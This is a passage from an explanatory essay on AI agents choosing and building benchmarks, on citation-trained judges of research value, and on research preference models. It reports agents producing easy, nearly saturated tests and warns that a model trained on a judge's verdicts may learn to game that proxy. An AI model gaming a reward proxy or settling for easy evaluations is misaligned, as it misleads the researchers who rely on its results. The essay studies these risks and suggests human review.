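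Without human direction, the agent built an easy benchmark. Muse Spark scored 90 out of 100 on the selected version, and Claude Opus 5, one of the outside models, scored 98. People then directed the agent to build a test of whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms. When they gave it detailed instructions and a set of sources, the scores fell to 43.5 for Muse Spark and 65.9 for Opus 5. When they gave it only a one-sentence instruction for the same test, Muse Spark scored 84.4 and Opus 5 scored 83.1.

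This agent had every incentive to make its benchmark hard, but the one it produced was nearly saturated. So agents may end up with easy tests partly because they don't know how to make better ones. If so, removing the incentive to score high won't be enough to prevent poor benchmark choice. The evidence is weak, though, because only one run had no human direction, and it covered a different subject from the directed runs.

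*EvalResearchBench* instead rewards agents for building a cheap test of at least 100 questions whose scores for 13 models match the models' results on 14 established benchmarks. Impossible questions don't help. If every model scores zero, the test earns nothing for matching the scores and 50% for ranking pairs of models, the same as random guessing. A test that every model passes does equally badly.

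The best of the nine agents, Grok 4.7, built a test that ranked about 75% of model pairs in the same order as the established benchmarks. The highest possible score is about 91%, because those benchmarks partly disagree with one another. A simple baseline of 120 public questions, sampled according to quotas that people had set, reached 68%. Eight agents produced tests that ran on every model, but only four of those tests agreed with the established benchmarks more often than the baseline did on the same models.

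Some agents noticed saturation. Kimi K3 added harder coding problems when its pilot scores were near the maximum. This brought its scores closer to those of the established benchmarks but made its ranking of the models slightly worse, so harder questions weren't always more informative. DeepSeek V4 Pro also revised its coding tasks, but the final scores clustered near the top.

The agents could see the models' results on six of the established benchmarks but not on the other eight. Fable 5.1 best matched the visible scores, but Grok 4.7 best matched the hidden ones. Checking an agent-built test against benchmarks the agent hasn't seen is therefore a useful safeguard. But this only helps if people have already chosen benchmarks worth matching. Li and colleagues likewise write that nobody yet knows how to delegate deciding which problems are meaningful.

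### Judges of research value

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to make that kind of decision. They trained it on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, and the model saw only their titles, abstracts and dates.

Their best model chose correctly in 82.7% of 1,000 new pairs, compared with 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without this training. The trained model did about as well on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training pairs. It also picked the ICLR submission with the higher review score 88.5% of the time. Training still helped when both papers in a pair had links to the same senior researcher, so the model hadn't merely learned to recognise prestigious authors or institutions.

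Citations are still a proxy, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, and a risky one for choosing benchmarks. A paper that sets a record on a popular benchmark may collect citations from everyone who later reports a score there, even if they learned little from it. An agent that follows a citation-based judge could therefore favor popular benchmarks. The judge also can't determine from an abstract whether a gain is within the noise, and abstracts often don't mention missing baselines.

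The risk grows when the judge's verdicts are used as a training reward. Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of their judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. Its ideas beat those of the untrained model in 81.5% of comparisons, but three other language models decided the winners and nobody carried out the ideas. By Goodhart's law, a model trained this way may learn what makes an idea sound citable. It would be safer to use the judge to sort proposals for human reviewers, who could also check some low-ranked ones.

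Foster and colleagues' research preference models make a narrower prediction. They are existing language models, used without further training to choose which of 15 candidate programs an agent should run next. Foster and colleagues tested them on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine learning tasks scored so that 0 is the worst result among the agents and 1 is the best published result when the benchmark was released. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when a model compared the candidates by reading them, and to 0.729 when the model could also run five-minute pilots. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748.

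These models choose how to pursue a target that people have assigned. With their help, the agent scored 94.1% on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, where the best earlier agent had scored 90.4%. It also raised the record on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, from 94.2% to 95.7%. The SVAMP result came from better prompts and the standard technique of taking a majority vote over ten answers. The model helped the agent raise its score, but it wasn't used to decide whether SVAMP was worth the effort.

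AIRS-Bench's scoring formula could encourage a poor choice if agents were free to pick their tasks, because it measures progress by the logarithm of the remaining error. Before the final scaling for each task, the 1.5-point gain on SVAMP counts about as much as a gain from 60% to 70% would. This is a reasonable way to compare work on assigned tasks, but it gives an agent little reason to avoid nearly saturated benchmarks.

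A predicted score can thus replace a measured score and takes fewer resources to produce, but it has the same limits as a guide to what matters. A judge meant to improve benchmark choice would need different training examples, such as pairs of equally large gains where only one carried over to fresh data or larger models. Collecting those examples takes a lot of resources, because someone has to run the follow-up experiments, even for results that looked unimportant at the time.
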